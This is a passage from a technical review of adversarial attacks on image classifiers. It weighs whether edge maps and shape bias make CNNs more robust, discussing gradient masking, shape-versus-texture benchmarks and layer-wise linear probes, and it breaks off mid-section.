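| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 96.9% | 5.2% | 78.0% | 60.1% | 57.7% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 95.5% | 18.9% | 93.8% | 50.1% | 45.9% |
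| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 1.8% | 49.0% | 25.9% | 25.3% |
| Dog breeds | 89.9% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 25.0% | 20.7% |

Digits have clean, high-contrast strokes, and their edge maps lose almost nothing under attack. On every other dataset here, the edge maps of attacked images are still classified far more accurately than the attacked images themselves, but accuracy drops noticeably at 8/255. It falls by almost half on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, so "almost invariant" is too strong a description of edge maps on these datasets.

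On CIFAR-10, though, the edge classifier loses 23 points at a budget of 8/255 and less than one more at 32/255. A perturbation that was erasing edges should do much more damage at the larger budget. Part of the loss may instead come from a difference in how the clean and attacked maps were prepared. Running the attacked images' procedure at a budget of zero would show whether it does, but the tables don't include a separate figure for that.

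The largest drop was on dog breeds, the only dataset for which Borji used Sobel maps by default. A Sobel map without thresholds lets faint changes through, which could explain the result. But telling breeds apart depends on fine detail, and the dataset has only 356 test images.

### Classifiers that take edges as input

*Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) tests two ways of making a CNN rely on edges. EdgeNetRob extracts an edge map and trains the classifier on that map alone. EdgeGANRob also extracts an edge map, but a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to produce realistic pictures, fills in new texture before the image goes to the classifier. The aim is to replace the attacked texture with clean texture.

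EdgeNetRob became more robust but lost accuracy on clean images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023), a survey, calls this loss significant. EdgeGANRob recovered some of the clean accuracy while remaining robust. Sun and colleagues concluded that the benefit depends on the data and on how a system uses the edges. They proposed a modified detector, Robust Canny, because ordinary edge detectors are sensitive to perturbations.

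The edge classifiers in Borji's table share EdgeNetRob's basic design. Keeping only the edges lowers their clean accuracy by about one point on digits, 19 points on Imagenette and 40 points on CIFAR-10. Borji also tried regenerating images from edge maps with a GAN. On digits and small clothing images, this system matched an ordinary classifier's clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the generated images were poor and clean accuracy fell.

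His main proposal, edge-guided adversarial training, adds the edge map to the image as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. Training gives equal weight to clean and attacked inputs. The attack perturbs all four channels, including the edge map. Before classifying an image, the full system replaces the attacked edge channel with a new one computed from the attacked colours. The strongest version also does this during training.

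The results below are for CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack at 8/255. Borji fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet152.

| Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy | Attacked, edge channel left as it is | Attacked, edge channel recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 80.7% | 45.0% (no edge channel) | – |
| Image and edges | 78.8% | 42.9% | 50.4% |
| Image and edges, recomputed in training too | 83.4% | 15.5% | 66.1% |

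At 32/255 the gap is wider. The image-only network scores 31.6% on clean images and 5.6% under attack, while the strongest version scores 77.6% and 39.2%.

The contrast between 15.5% and 66.1% shows why the higher figure is not a safe estimate of robustness: it measures robustness to an attack on a different system, one that does not recompute its edges. PGD found perturbations that defeat the network by optimising the colours and the edge channel to work together, but the defence then discarded the perturbed edge channel. An attacker who knew that the system recomputes its edges would ignore that channel and look for colour changes that still work after the recomputation.

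Other results in the study are hard to explain if the attacks were as strong as they could be. On Fashion-MNIST (the clothing pictures) at 64/255, the strongest version scored 69.0% against forty steps of PGD and 61.1% against the single step of FGSM, although PGD is normally the more damaging attack. Borji explains this by arguing that PGD fools a network with less change to the image and so damages the edges less. That may be right, but it also means that PGD was optimising against the network without the recomputed edges. On dogs and cats at 32/255, the system labelled 97.2% of attacked images correctly but only 81.7% of clean ones. Most likely, the network learned to predict the correct label from the perturbation, which the attack had computed from that label.

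It is also unclear how much the networks rely on the edges. Borji suggests that the edge map acts as a checksum, which the network relies on when the other channels mislead it. He tested this on Fashion-MNIST by blanking one part of the input at a time. The network trained with PGD at 64/255 fits his account, with an accuracy of 76.0% without the image and 44.7% without the edges. But the network trained at 8/255, the usual budget, depended mostly on the image. Its accuracy was 24.6% without the image and 71.7% without the edges.

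The gain was much smaller when Borji added edges to two forms of adversarial training that need less computation, again measured on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose from 44.9% to 45.2% with one, and from an average of 38.1% to 41.6% with the other. But the three runs with edges behind that second average ranged widely, at 26.5%, 65.6% and 32.6%, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Hard thresholds hide the attacker's path

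Canny's thresholds can cause gradient masking, just as rounding pixel values can. If a pixel has an edge strength of 240 and the threshold is 230, darkening a neighbouring pixel slightly lowers the strength to 239 but doesn't change the map. The gradient of the classifier's loss through the map is therefore zero, even though darkening the neighbour further would delete the edge.

A threshold that masks gradients also permanently removes small disturbances, as in the flat-patch example, so masking does not prove that an edge-based defence is weak. But a failed PGD attack looks the same whether the threshold removed the disturbance or only masked the gradient.

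One of Borji's comparisons suggests that the thresholds account for much of the protection. When PGD could alter the edge map directly by up to 8/255, adding faint grey smudges that no Canny detector would produce, the edge classifier's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 7.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.0% to 6.4% on Imagenette. A network trained on edges is about as fragile as any other, but it holds up better when the attack has to pass through a detector with hard thresholds.

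Borji recognised the problem and tried to get around it with differentiable substitutes for Canny. In one test he used HED, an edge detector that is a CNN and gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. He trained a classifier on HED maps of Imagenette pictures, then attacked the detector and classifier together. Five steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced accuracy on 500 images from 79.3% to 0.3%. He then ran the same attacked images through Canny and gave the resulting maps to the classifier trained on Canny maps. Its accuracy fell from 76.7% to 54.8%.

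In another test, on handwritten digits, Borji trained a small network to imitate Canny's output. Attacks on the imitation succeeded, but most of the attacked digits did not fool the classifier that used the real detector. He attributes this to Canny's binary output.

Both tests are transfer attacks, in which the attacker crafts a perturbation on one system and uses it against another. Borji calls them adaptive, and they do take the edge detector into account, but he notes that HED maps differ markedly from Canny maps, and the attacker never checks progress against the real system. A stronger adaptive attack would run the real Canny detector at every step to check the classifier's prediction, and use the smooth imitation only to estimate the gradient. It would also target the full system with image and edges together, which neither test did. Since a crude transfer attack caused a loss of 22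 points on Imagenette, a better attack would probably do more damage.

Borji ran further transfer attacks using substitute networks trained to copy the defended ones from colour images alone. These attacks did little harm on CIFAR-10, where the strongest version still scored 76.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the substitutes labelled only 0.8% of clean images correctly. They had not learned to copy the defended network, so their failure to fool it is not evidence that it is robust.

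Gradient masking does not stop attacks that need no gradient. The Boundary attack, for instance, uses only the label the system returns, and moves towards the original image while keeping that label wrong. When Borji ran it on 500 digits, the network with an edge channel scored 0.1%, and recomputing the edges afterwards brought accuracy back to 96.5%. These figures imply that the attack targeted the network without the recomputation. Recomputing the Canny edges at each step of the attack would have tested the defence fairly, without a differentiable substitute.

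Borji argues that any successful adaptive attack would have to alter the edges, and that a person would probably notice the changes. The 60-pixel contour is a counterexample in principle, because changing the brightness by 3 steps can remove it. It is still not known whether such contours are common enough to change a classifier's decision, and Borji's experiments do not settle this.

### Attacks on the edge detector itself

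*Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* (Cosgrove and Yuille, 2019) also attacked HED. HED's convolutional layers come from VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, and were trained further on photographs in which people had drawn the boundaries. HED predicts edges at five depths of the network and combines the predictions. The deeper predictions draw on large areas of the image.

Cosgrove and Yuille used an iterated form of FGSM with ten steps and a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. They ran the attack with four goals in turn: to raise the detector's loss in any way, to remove edges everywhere, to create edges everywhere, and to swap edges and non-edges. They scored the output on 200 test photographs by its F-score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of predicted edges that are real with the share of real edges that the detector finds.

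| Budget | Any error | Remove edges | Create edges | Swap edges and non-edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 2/255 | 0.680 | 0.731 | 0.726 | 0.637 |
| 8/255 | 0.588 | 0.645 | 0.642 | 0.332 |
| 16/255 | 0.545 | 0.573 | 0.580 | 0.312 |

Swapping did by far the most harm, and a perturbation of 8/255 was enough to cause most of it. In another demonstration, Cosgrove and Yuille chose an edge pattern in advance and used a perturbation of 16/255 to make HED detect it in an unrelated photograph.

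Even so, the attacks usually failed to remove unambiguous edges. In a photograph of a buffalo, the high-contrast outline of a leg survived, while the boundary between a mountain and the sky did not. The leg is visible from a few pixels, but finding the boundary takes a wider view. Cosgrove and Yuille's loss function may also have made edges harder to remove, because it counted every pixel equally and most pixels are not edges. Attacking any of HED's four later outputs worked better than attacking the earliest one. Cosgrove and Yuille suggest this is because the later outputs give the attacker more layers to exploit and each value in them depends on more pixels.

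This fits the limit on how much an attack can change a single filter's output. A strong local edge is difficult to cancel, but HED's response to a faint boundary depends on many layers, where small changes can add up.

Cosgrove and Yuille also measured how much the edges in the image itself had changed, a measurement that Borji's pictures lack. They computed a Laplacian map of each photograph, a simple edge measure without thresholds, and compared the maps before and after the attack using a similarity index on which identical images score 1. At 16/255, the index fell to between 0.28 and 0.34, although the overall size of the perturbations was only 9% to 11% of the image's. A Laplacian filter responds strongly to fine noise, so an edge map without thresholds can change a great deal even when a person would still recognise the outlines in the image.

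Perturbations made to attack HED also fooled networks that perform other tasks. On ImageNet, VGG16's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 14.3% under a version of the edge-creating attack that randomly resized the image between steps. This drop is unsurprising because HED is built from VGG16, but ResNet18 and ResNet152, which don't share HED's architecture, also lost 40 and 34 percentage points. Accuracy also fell in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. Shuffling the perturbation's pixels removed the effect on classifiers, so the effect depended on the pattern and not just the amount of noise.

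Cosgrove and Yuille interpret their result to mean that later processing in a CNN depends on edges and fails when they are obscured. But HED inherited layers trained to recognise objects, so an attack on it may disturb many features that image networks share, including texture. To distinguish between these explanations, one would have to show that the classifier fails because its edge responses changed.

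### Learning from edges without extracting them

*The Shape of Events* avoids the masking problem because its classifiers take ordinary photographs as input, and edge information enters only through training. An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures, so it registers mainly contours and other sharp transitions. The researchers used a network trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs as a teacher. A second network, the student, learned from the photographs and their labels while also matching the teacher's predictions. The student has no threshold to block the gradient, so PGD can follow the gradient through the whole network.

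The student resisted attacks better than a conventionally trained network, but only at budgets up to 1/255. Larger budgets defeated every network tested. Across five architectures, two attacks and three budgets, the students did better in 19 of 30 cases, and most of the exceptions were in the two largest networks. The advantage disappeared when both networks were trained with a stronger recipe. Average accuracy under PGD was then 16.3% for the student and 16.7% for the conventional network, and under FGSM the student was six points worse.

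In a control experiment, a teacher trained on Canny edge maps correctly classified 55.8% of ImageNet's Canny maps among 1,000 classes, so edge maps evidently carry a lot of information about what an object is. Its student was slightly more robust than the ordinary network but less robust than the event-camera student.

Adversarial training gave far more resistance than either teacher did. But the adversarially trained network was the worst of nine at classifying Canny maps, with 4.4% correct compared with 10.8% for the ordinary network. A network can therefore be robust to small perturbations without being able to recognise objects from Canny edges. It may still use edges in ordinary photographs, since Canny maps look very different from them.

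Defences based on extracted shape are still appearing. *ShapePuri* (2026) proposes supplementing attacked images with signed distance functions. These give each pixel's distance from a contour, and the sign shows whether the pixel is inside or outside it. If the system derives those contours from the attacked image, the attacker must be able to optimise through that step too for the test to be fair.

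### What "edges survive" means

Edges "survive" an attack if the detector returns nearly the same edge map for the attacked image as for the original. The attack here is designed to fool a classifier, so the attacker has no reason to change the edge map. The claim that edges survive such attacks is well supported for high-contrast outlines and detectors with thresholds, but less so for faint or cluttered scenes.

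For a classifier that takes edges as input, an edge map survives an attack only if an attacker who knows about the edge extraction still can't change the map enough to change the label. Borji's attacks do not show that edge maps survive in this sense.

An edge map survives an attack on its detector if the detector keeps finding the same edges when the attacker tries to move them. HED does this only at its clearest edges. A Canny detector is guaranteed to preserve strong edges and flat areas under sufficiently small perturbations, but this guarantee doesn't cover edges near its thresholds.

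## Does relying on shape make a classifier harder to fool?

Edges that survive an attack are of little help to a classifier that relies on other features. If a CNN recognises a panda mainly by the texture of its fur, faint changes to fine detail could mislead it while the outline stays intact. Training the network to rely on the outline should then make it harder to fool.

### A cat with elephant skin

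In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested whether networks rely more on shape or texture by using pictures in which the two conflict. They made these "cue-conflict" images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, combining photographs of objects with close-ups of textures. For an image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

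The full test has 1,280 images in 16 everyday categories, such as bear, car and clock. Geirhos and colleagues used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, so a network that missed a cue in the combined image had recognised it in the original. Human participants saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons.

The shape-bias score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

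shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%, while AlexNet scored 42.9%, InceptionV1 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Even when told to ignore the shape and choose the texture, people showed a substantial shape bias.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the conventionally trained network.

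ImageNet may explain the bias towards texture. BagNets are CNNs whose units each take input from only a small patch of the image. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of stylised ones. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet without using outlines.

### What the score leaves out

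Suppose a model sees 100 cue-conflict images and gives 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 20 others. Its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. A model that gives 5 shape answers, 15 texture answers and 80 others also scores 25%, although it mostly recognises neither cue. The score can also rise when a model gets no better at recognising shape. If the first model's texture answers fall from 60 to 20 and its shape answers stay at 20, its shape bias doubles to 50%.

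Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found something similar in real networks. They stored the numbers inside several ResNets with less and less precision, from 32 bits down to 2. As the precision fell, the networks' accuracy on ImageNet dropped but their shape bias rose. Separate tests showed that the networks became worse at recognising both shape and texture.

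The score also depends on which answers the test allows. ImageNet classifiers choose among 1,000 classes, but the cue-conflict test limits them to those that belong to its 16 categories. With this restriction, the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested matched the shape 20% of the time and the texture 30% on average. Without it, the figures were 4% and 21%. Calculated from these averages, shape bias (shape matches divided by shape and texture matches combined) is 40% with the restriction and 16% without it.

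Some cue-conflict images are hard for people too. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to identify the cues, agreement was 0.73 on the shape and 0.29 on the texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Their alternative, REFINED-BIAS, tests shape and texture in separate images. It uses ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry. A network scores 1 if it ranks the correct class first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. The average score for each cue measures how well the network recognises it, which the original ratio does not. On this benchmark, texture accounts for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict test. However, the shape and texture tests use different objects, so this share depends partly on how difficult the chosen classes are. REFINED-BIAS also can't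 show which cue a network follows when the two disagree.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the original conclusion. They point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which strengthens the texture cue. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

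Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of making cues compete. They cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

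The table shows the share of original accuracy that remained. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions. The version here is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and lets each patch exchange information with all the others.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
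| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 (a small CNN) | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. A better training recipe more than doubled the same architecture's score in the local-shape test, so this reliance isn't built into the design. It also varies with the subject matter, as networks trained on medical images depended more on colour and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture.

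The comparison between shape and texture is uneven, though. By the researchers' measures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. ResNet-50 may have performed well under the filter because about half the texture remained. Shuffling also creates false edges where tiles meet, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may affect the results.

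The two experiments also test different things. A network might recognise a smoothed picture of a cat from its contours and still label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Burgert and colleagues provide evidence that CNNs can often classify images with less texture, but CNNs may still favour texture when it conflicts with shape. An adversarial perturbation creates this kind of conflict, because it adds evidence for a wrong class to a picture whose outline still matches the right one.

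### Contours and the arrangement of parts

"Shape" can mean local contours, such as the curve of an ear, or how an object's parts fit together. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, separated the two with picture puzzles. Each puzzle has 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, and can be rearranged to form another, such as an elephant. Both pictures contain the same local textures and contours, so a network must use the arrangement to tell them apart.

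A network earns a point only if it recognises both pictures in a pair. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about 1.2% of the time (1/81). ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, and BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. A vision transformer trained on labelled images scored 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images and captions, scored 77.8%, although the two transformers had similar accuracy on ImageNet.

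Stylised training and adversarial training both greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the puzzle score. A network with a high shape bias may therefore be responding more to fragments of contour than to texture, without recognising the whole outline. Consistent with this, ResNet-50's internal responses at every layer were more alike for two different animals made from the same pieces than for two pictures of the same animal made from different pieces.

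The puzzles are computer-generated paintings on grey backgrounds, so the exact scores may not carry over to photographs. But the shape-bias formula alone doesn't explain the large gap between ResNet-50 and SigLIP, because weakening a network's response to texture cannot by itself raise the puzzle score.

### Does adversarial training raise shape bias?

Adversarial training raises the score on the cue-conflict test. In *The Shape of Events*, it increased a ResNet-34's shape bias from 0.212 to 0.572, compared with 0.428 for stylised training. Doshi and colleagues found that shape bias rose with the perturbation budget used in training. Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training increased shape bias across 12 ResNet-50s by more than methods designed to promote shape did.

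There is much less evidence that these networks become better at recognising shape. In *The Shape of Events*, the stylised network had the highest accuracy on Canny maps, sketches and black-and-white images. The adversarially trained network had a higher shape bias but came last on Canny maps. On REFINED-BIAS, adversarial training did not significantly change the balance between shape and texture and did not improve recognition of either.

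Kim and colleagues present that result as support for their benchmark because they assumed that adversarial training should not affect the balance. This is somewhat circular, since that assumption is part of what a benchmark should test. Still, the puzzle scores and the Canny maps suggest the same conclusion.

The formula could explain the increase, because it leaves out answers that match neither shape nor texture. Suppose an ordinary network gives 20 shape answers, 70 texture answers and 10 others, for a shape bias of 22%. After adversarial training, it responds less to fine detail and gives 20 shape answers, 15 texture answers and 65 others. Its shape bias is now 57%, about the same increase as in the ResNet-34, but it recognises no more shapes than before. The published ratios do not show how much of the real increase arose this way.

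### Does raising shape bias stop attacks?

Testing the link in the other direction requires networks whose shape bias rose for reasons other than adversarial training. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Some were trained on stylised images, some on images altered in other ways, and some on attacked images. Using a single architecture matters because differences in design could affect both shape bias and robustness.

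The attack on each network used forty steps of PGD with a budget of 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the usual 8/255. The budget was small because networks without adversarial training are so easy to fool. The conventionally trained network still classified 18.4% of the images correctly. However, the step size was 2/255, four times the budget, so each step sent almost every pixel it changed to the upper or lower limit of the budget. A finer search might have found more errors.

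Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant correlation between shape bias and robust accuracy among the networks without adversarial training, one of which had a shape bias of 0.81. This doesn't rule out a small benefit, especially since the shape bias score is imperfect, but a clear trend should have appeared if shape bias were the main cause of robustness.

Among the adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy was highest when shape bias was around 0.5 and lower when shape bias was higher or lower than that. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a balance of shape and texture may work best, but warn that the correlation may be spurious. Their accuracy figures support the warning. The table compares the conventionally trained network with two from a series of adversarially trained ones, and the last column shows accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy.

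| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 76.2% | 18.4% | 24% |
| Adversarial, highest robust accuracy in the series | 70.4% | 64.4% | 91% |
| Adversarial, largest training budget in the series | 56.1% | 53.6% | 96% |

The network trained with the largest budget has lower robust accuracy because it makes more mistakes on clean images. It loses less of its clean accuracy to the attack. At least in this series, the drop in robust accuracy at high training budgets does not mean that the network has become easier to fool.

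The event-camera method in *The Shape of Events* raised the ResNet-34 student's shape bias from 0.212 to 0.375, but brought only the small, unreliable gain in robustness seen earlier. Together with Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison, this suggests that raising shape bias without adversarial training provides little protection at the attack budgets normally used.

### Noise and blur are not attacks

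Much of the belief that shape makes networks robust comes from tests with random noise, blur and other common distortions. Unlike an attacker's changes, these distortions are not chosen to make the classifier fail, so resisting them is weak evidence that a network can resist PGD attacks.

Geirhos and colleagues reported their networks' errors on ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of distortion, but did not test the networks against adversarial attacks. The scores below are error rates relative to AlexNet's, which is set to 100, so lower is better.

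| ResNet-50 training images | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Average of 15 distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 71.2 | 88.8 | 77.3 |
| Both | 66.2 | 69.6 | 69.3 |

Training on stylised images alone helped with noise but made the network much worse on blurred images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the network depended on sharp edges, which blur removes. On average, it did slightly worse than the conventional network, even though its shape bias was 81%. Training on both stylised and ordinary images gave the best average, perhaps because the network saw more varied pictures.

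Later studies conflict even on whether shape bias helps with noise. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compared networks trained on differently altered images. Those with a higher shape bias were usually more robust to changes in style but less robust to noise, and the paper argues that shape bias does not cause the improvement. Doshi and colleagues compared many architectures and found that networks with a higher shape bias tended to be more robust to noise (correlation 0.62). The puzzle score was a better predictor (0.81). Differences in architecture and training data could explain part of both correlations.

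Some papers describe a method as promoting shape without checking that it does. Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, tested two kinds of training penalty that they expected to favour shape. Average accuracy on distorted CIFAR-10 images rose from 68.3% to 68.6% with one and 69.1% with the other. Both improved accuracy on blurred images but slightly reduced it on noisy ones. The researchers did not measure shape bias or resistance to attacks.

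### Coarse patterns and fine detail

Spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness varies across an image, is another way to describe what a network uses. Broad areas of light and dark have low frequencies, and fine detail has high ones. Texture often depends on high frequencies, but sharp outlines do too, so "low frequency" and "shape" are not the same thing.

Gavrikov and Keuper filtered either the high or the low frequencies out of images and measured how well networks recognised them. A network trained on stylised images, with a shape bias of 0.81, kept 0.56 of its accuracy when only low frequencies remained, while the conventional network kept 0.63. Stylised training had increased the network's use of shape without making it better at using coarse patterns.

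Robustness to attacks was more closely related to which frequencies a network used than to its shape bias. Across all 48 networks, those that did better with low frequencies tended to have higher robust accuracy. Only networks that made almost no use of high frequencies reached the highest robust accuracy, but others that ignored them were much less robust. Among the adversarially trained networks, those that depended too strongly on low frequencies tended to have lower robust accuracy. Ignoring fine detail may therefore be necessary for a CNN to resist attacks well, but it isn't sufficient.

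A related test adds noise at one frequency at a time to find which frequencies an observer needs. People recognise objects using a band about one octave wide, with its highest frequency about twice its lowest. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), by Subramanian and colleagues, found that the networks' bands were two to four times as wide, so noise that people could ignore disrupted the networks. Band properties accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias between networks, and for 66% of the variation in robustness among adversarially trained networks.

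Subramanian and colleagues recommend looking for ways to narrow the band, but in their results, adversarial training made networks more robust while widening it further. A wide band by itself therefore can't be the direct cause of weakness to attacks.

Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the test with 50,000 images per condition instead of about 30. The band's centre did not correlate with any of their benchmarks, and the correlation with its width had many exceptions. They concluded that the band explains little about how well networks classify unfamiliar or attacked images.

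### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that classifiers can be fooled because they use faint patterns in photographs that predict the class but that people can't make sense of. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that improves accuracy. An attacker can use a small perturbation to reverse some of these patterns, which they call non-robust features. Their explanation does not depend on the division between shape and texture.

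In a two-class task, let the label y be +1 or −1 and let f(x) be the value of a feature in image x. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero. It is non-robust if that average falls below zero when an attacker applies the worst perturbation within the budget to each image.

Their best-known experiment trained a network on images that look mislabelled to a person. They perturbed each photograph in a dataset until an existing classifier gave it a different label, then stored it with that label, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat". Only the small perturbations connected the images to their new labels. Yet the new network could classify unaltered photographs well above chance, so it must have learned something about real cats from the perturbations.

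In one version, the target class was random, so the visible animal gave no information about the new label. In the other, each class always had the same target. If every dog has the label "cat", a network that learns from the visible shape will call real dogs cats. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains that the network could learn from both kinds of feature in this version, but they indicated different classes in ordinary photographs. The network still learned the non-robust features well enough to use them on real images.

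The main reply is that some adversarial examples are bugs, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* defines as errors that come from blind spots in one particular set of weights and do not directly use predictive patterns in the data. The relabelling experiment can't rule them out. If half of the perturbations contained real cat patterns and the other half exploited flaws specific to the first network, a new network could still learn about cats from the first half. The experiment shows that perturbations can carry useful information, but not that every successful attack works this way.

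Non-robust features may not be textures of the kind used in the cue-conflict test. That test uses visible textures such as elephant skin, whereas a perturbation at 8/255 may be hard to see. Stylised training removes the link between visible texture and class, but a network could still learn faint patterns in contours or in anything else the style transfer preserves. This may be why a high shape bias offers so little protection.

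### How other evidence can outvote shape

A classifier's last layer adds up evidence for each class. Suppose a network labels an image "panda" when the evidence for panda minus the evidence for ostrich is above zero. On a clean photograph, shape contributes +3 to this difference and non-robust features contribute +4, totalling +7. An attack can reduce the shape contribution by only 0.5, but it can reduce the non-robust contribution by 9. The total becomes 2.5 − 5 = −2.5, so the network labels the image "ostrich" even though the shape contribution is still positive.

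Now suppose that training on stylised images raises the shape contribution to +5 and lowers the non-robust contribution to +1. Shape then provides most of the evidence on a clean photograph. But if an attacker can still lower the shape contribution by 0.5 and the non-robust contribution by 9, the total becomes 4.5 − 8 = −3.5, and the attack succeeds by a larger margin than before. The result depends on how far a perturbation can move the evidence, which cannot be determined from the clean contributions.

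Adversarial training directly reduces that movement. If it leaves shape at +3, reduces the non-robust contribution to +0.5 and limits its shift to 1, the attacked total is 2.5 − 0.5 = +2. The network still recognises the panda, although it has not become better at recognising shapes.

These numbers are invented, and they assume that an attack barely changes the shape evidence. That is reasonable for strong edges in the first layer, but less certain for a unit deep in the network that recognises a panda's head, because small changes can add up over the layers before it. The network can therefore give a wrong answer either because other evidence outweighs intact shape evidence or because the attack has corrupted the shape evidence.

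## At which layer does the evidence turn to the wrong class?

Researchers have examined networks at every depth to find out whether an attack corrupts the evidence for the right class or only outweighs it. Their results seem to conflict. Linear probes trained on each layer usually predict the right class until the last few layers, but direct comparisons of activations can show differences between clean and attacked images as early as the first block.

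### Predicting the class from every layer

For an image x, let hₗ(x) be the activations of layer l, flattened into one long list. A linear probe computes a score for each class,

sₗ(x) = Wₗ · hₗ(x) + bₗ

and predicts the class with the highest score. The experimenter freezes the network, trains only the probe's weights Wₗ and biases bₗ, and does this separately for each layer. Passing an attacked image through the network then gives one prediction per layer. If an attack makes the network label a dog as a car, the probes show how deep in the network "dog" still wins and where "car" overtakes it.

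Probes on early layers make more mistakes even on clean images, because the classes are harder to separate there. The useful comparison is therefore between clean and attacked images at the same layer. The network's next layer also applies different weights from the probe's to the same activations, so it can respond strongly to a change that hardly affects the probe.

### The right class survives until the last layers

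Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, trained such probes on an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet152 that they had fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They attacked 128 images at 8/255, aiming only to change the network's final answer. On clean images, probe accuracy rose from layer to layer. On attacked images, it was slightly lower at most layers and fell sharply only at the very last ones. The average probability of the attacker's target class rose only at those last layers.

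In the second measurement, the target class's probability stayed low at the intermediate layers. This rules out the possibility that these layers kept most of their accuracy while evidence for the target built up just behind the leading class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan ask whether a car altered to be labelled a tortoise would acquire features of a tortoise, such as the pattern of its shell, or keep its wheels and doors. Their result suggests that it would keep its wheels and doors, but only indirectly, because the probes predict ten whole classes and don't test for individual parts.

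The workshop paper *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* reports the same effect. It also used ResNet152 networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, so it adds little independent support. Its title is slightly too strong, since the probes at several of the last layers fail.

Exploratory tests on CLIP's image encoder suggest the same thing. The tests used photographs of fruit and vegetables, with probes for simple concepts such as "yellow" and "sphere" instead of classes. As an attack shifted the encoder's output from lemon to tomato, the oval probe faded in the last layer and the sphere probe became active. The sphere probe did not change in the first layer or a middle one. When the attack shifted the output from lemon to banana, the yellow probe stayed the same at every layer examined, as expected, since both fruits are yellow.

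These tests followed a few images, and the experimenters were not confident that their probes measured the intended concepts. The sphere probes worked better in later layers even on clean images, so an unchanged reading in the first layer may mean only that the probe could not detect roundness there.

### Clean and attacked activations can differ much earlier

Siddiqui and Breuel compared activations without predicting a class. They ran clean and attacked versions of 1,000 images through a ResNet-50 and sampled 100 positions from each image's activation maps. Each position gives a list of numbers, one per filter. They displayed these lists with t-SNE, which plots each list as a point on a flat map and tends to place similar lists close together.

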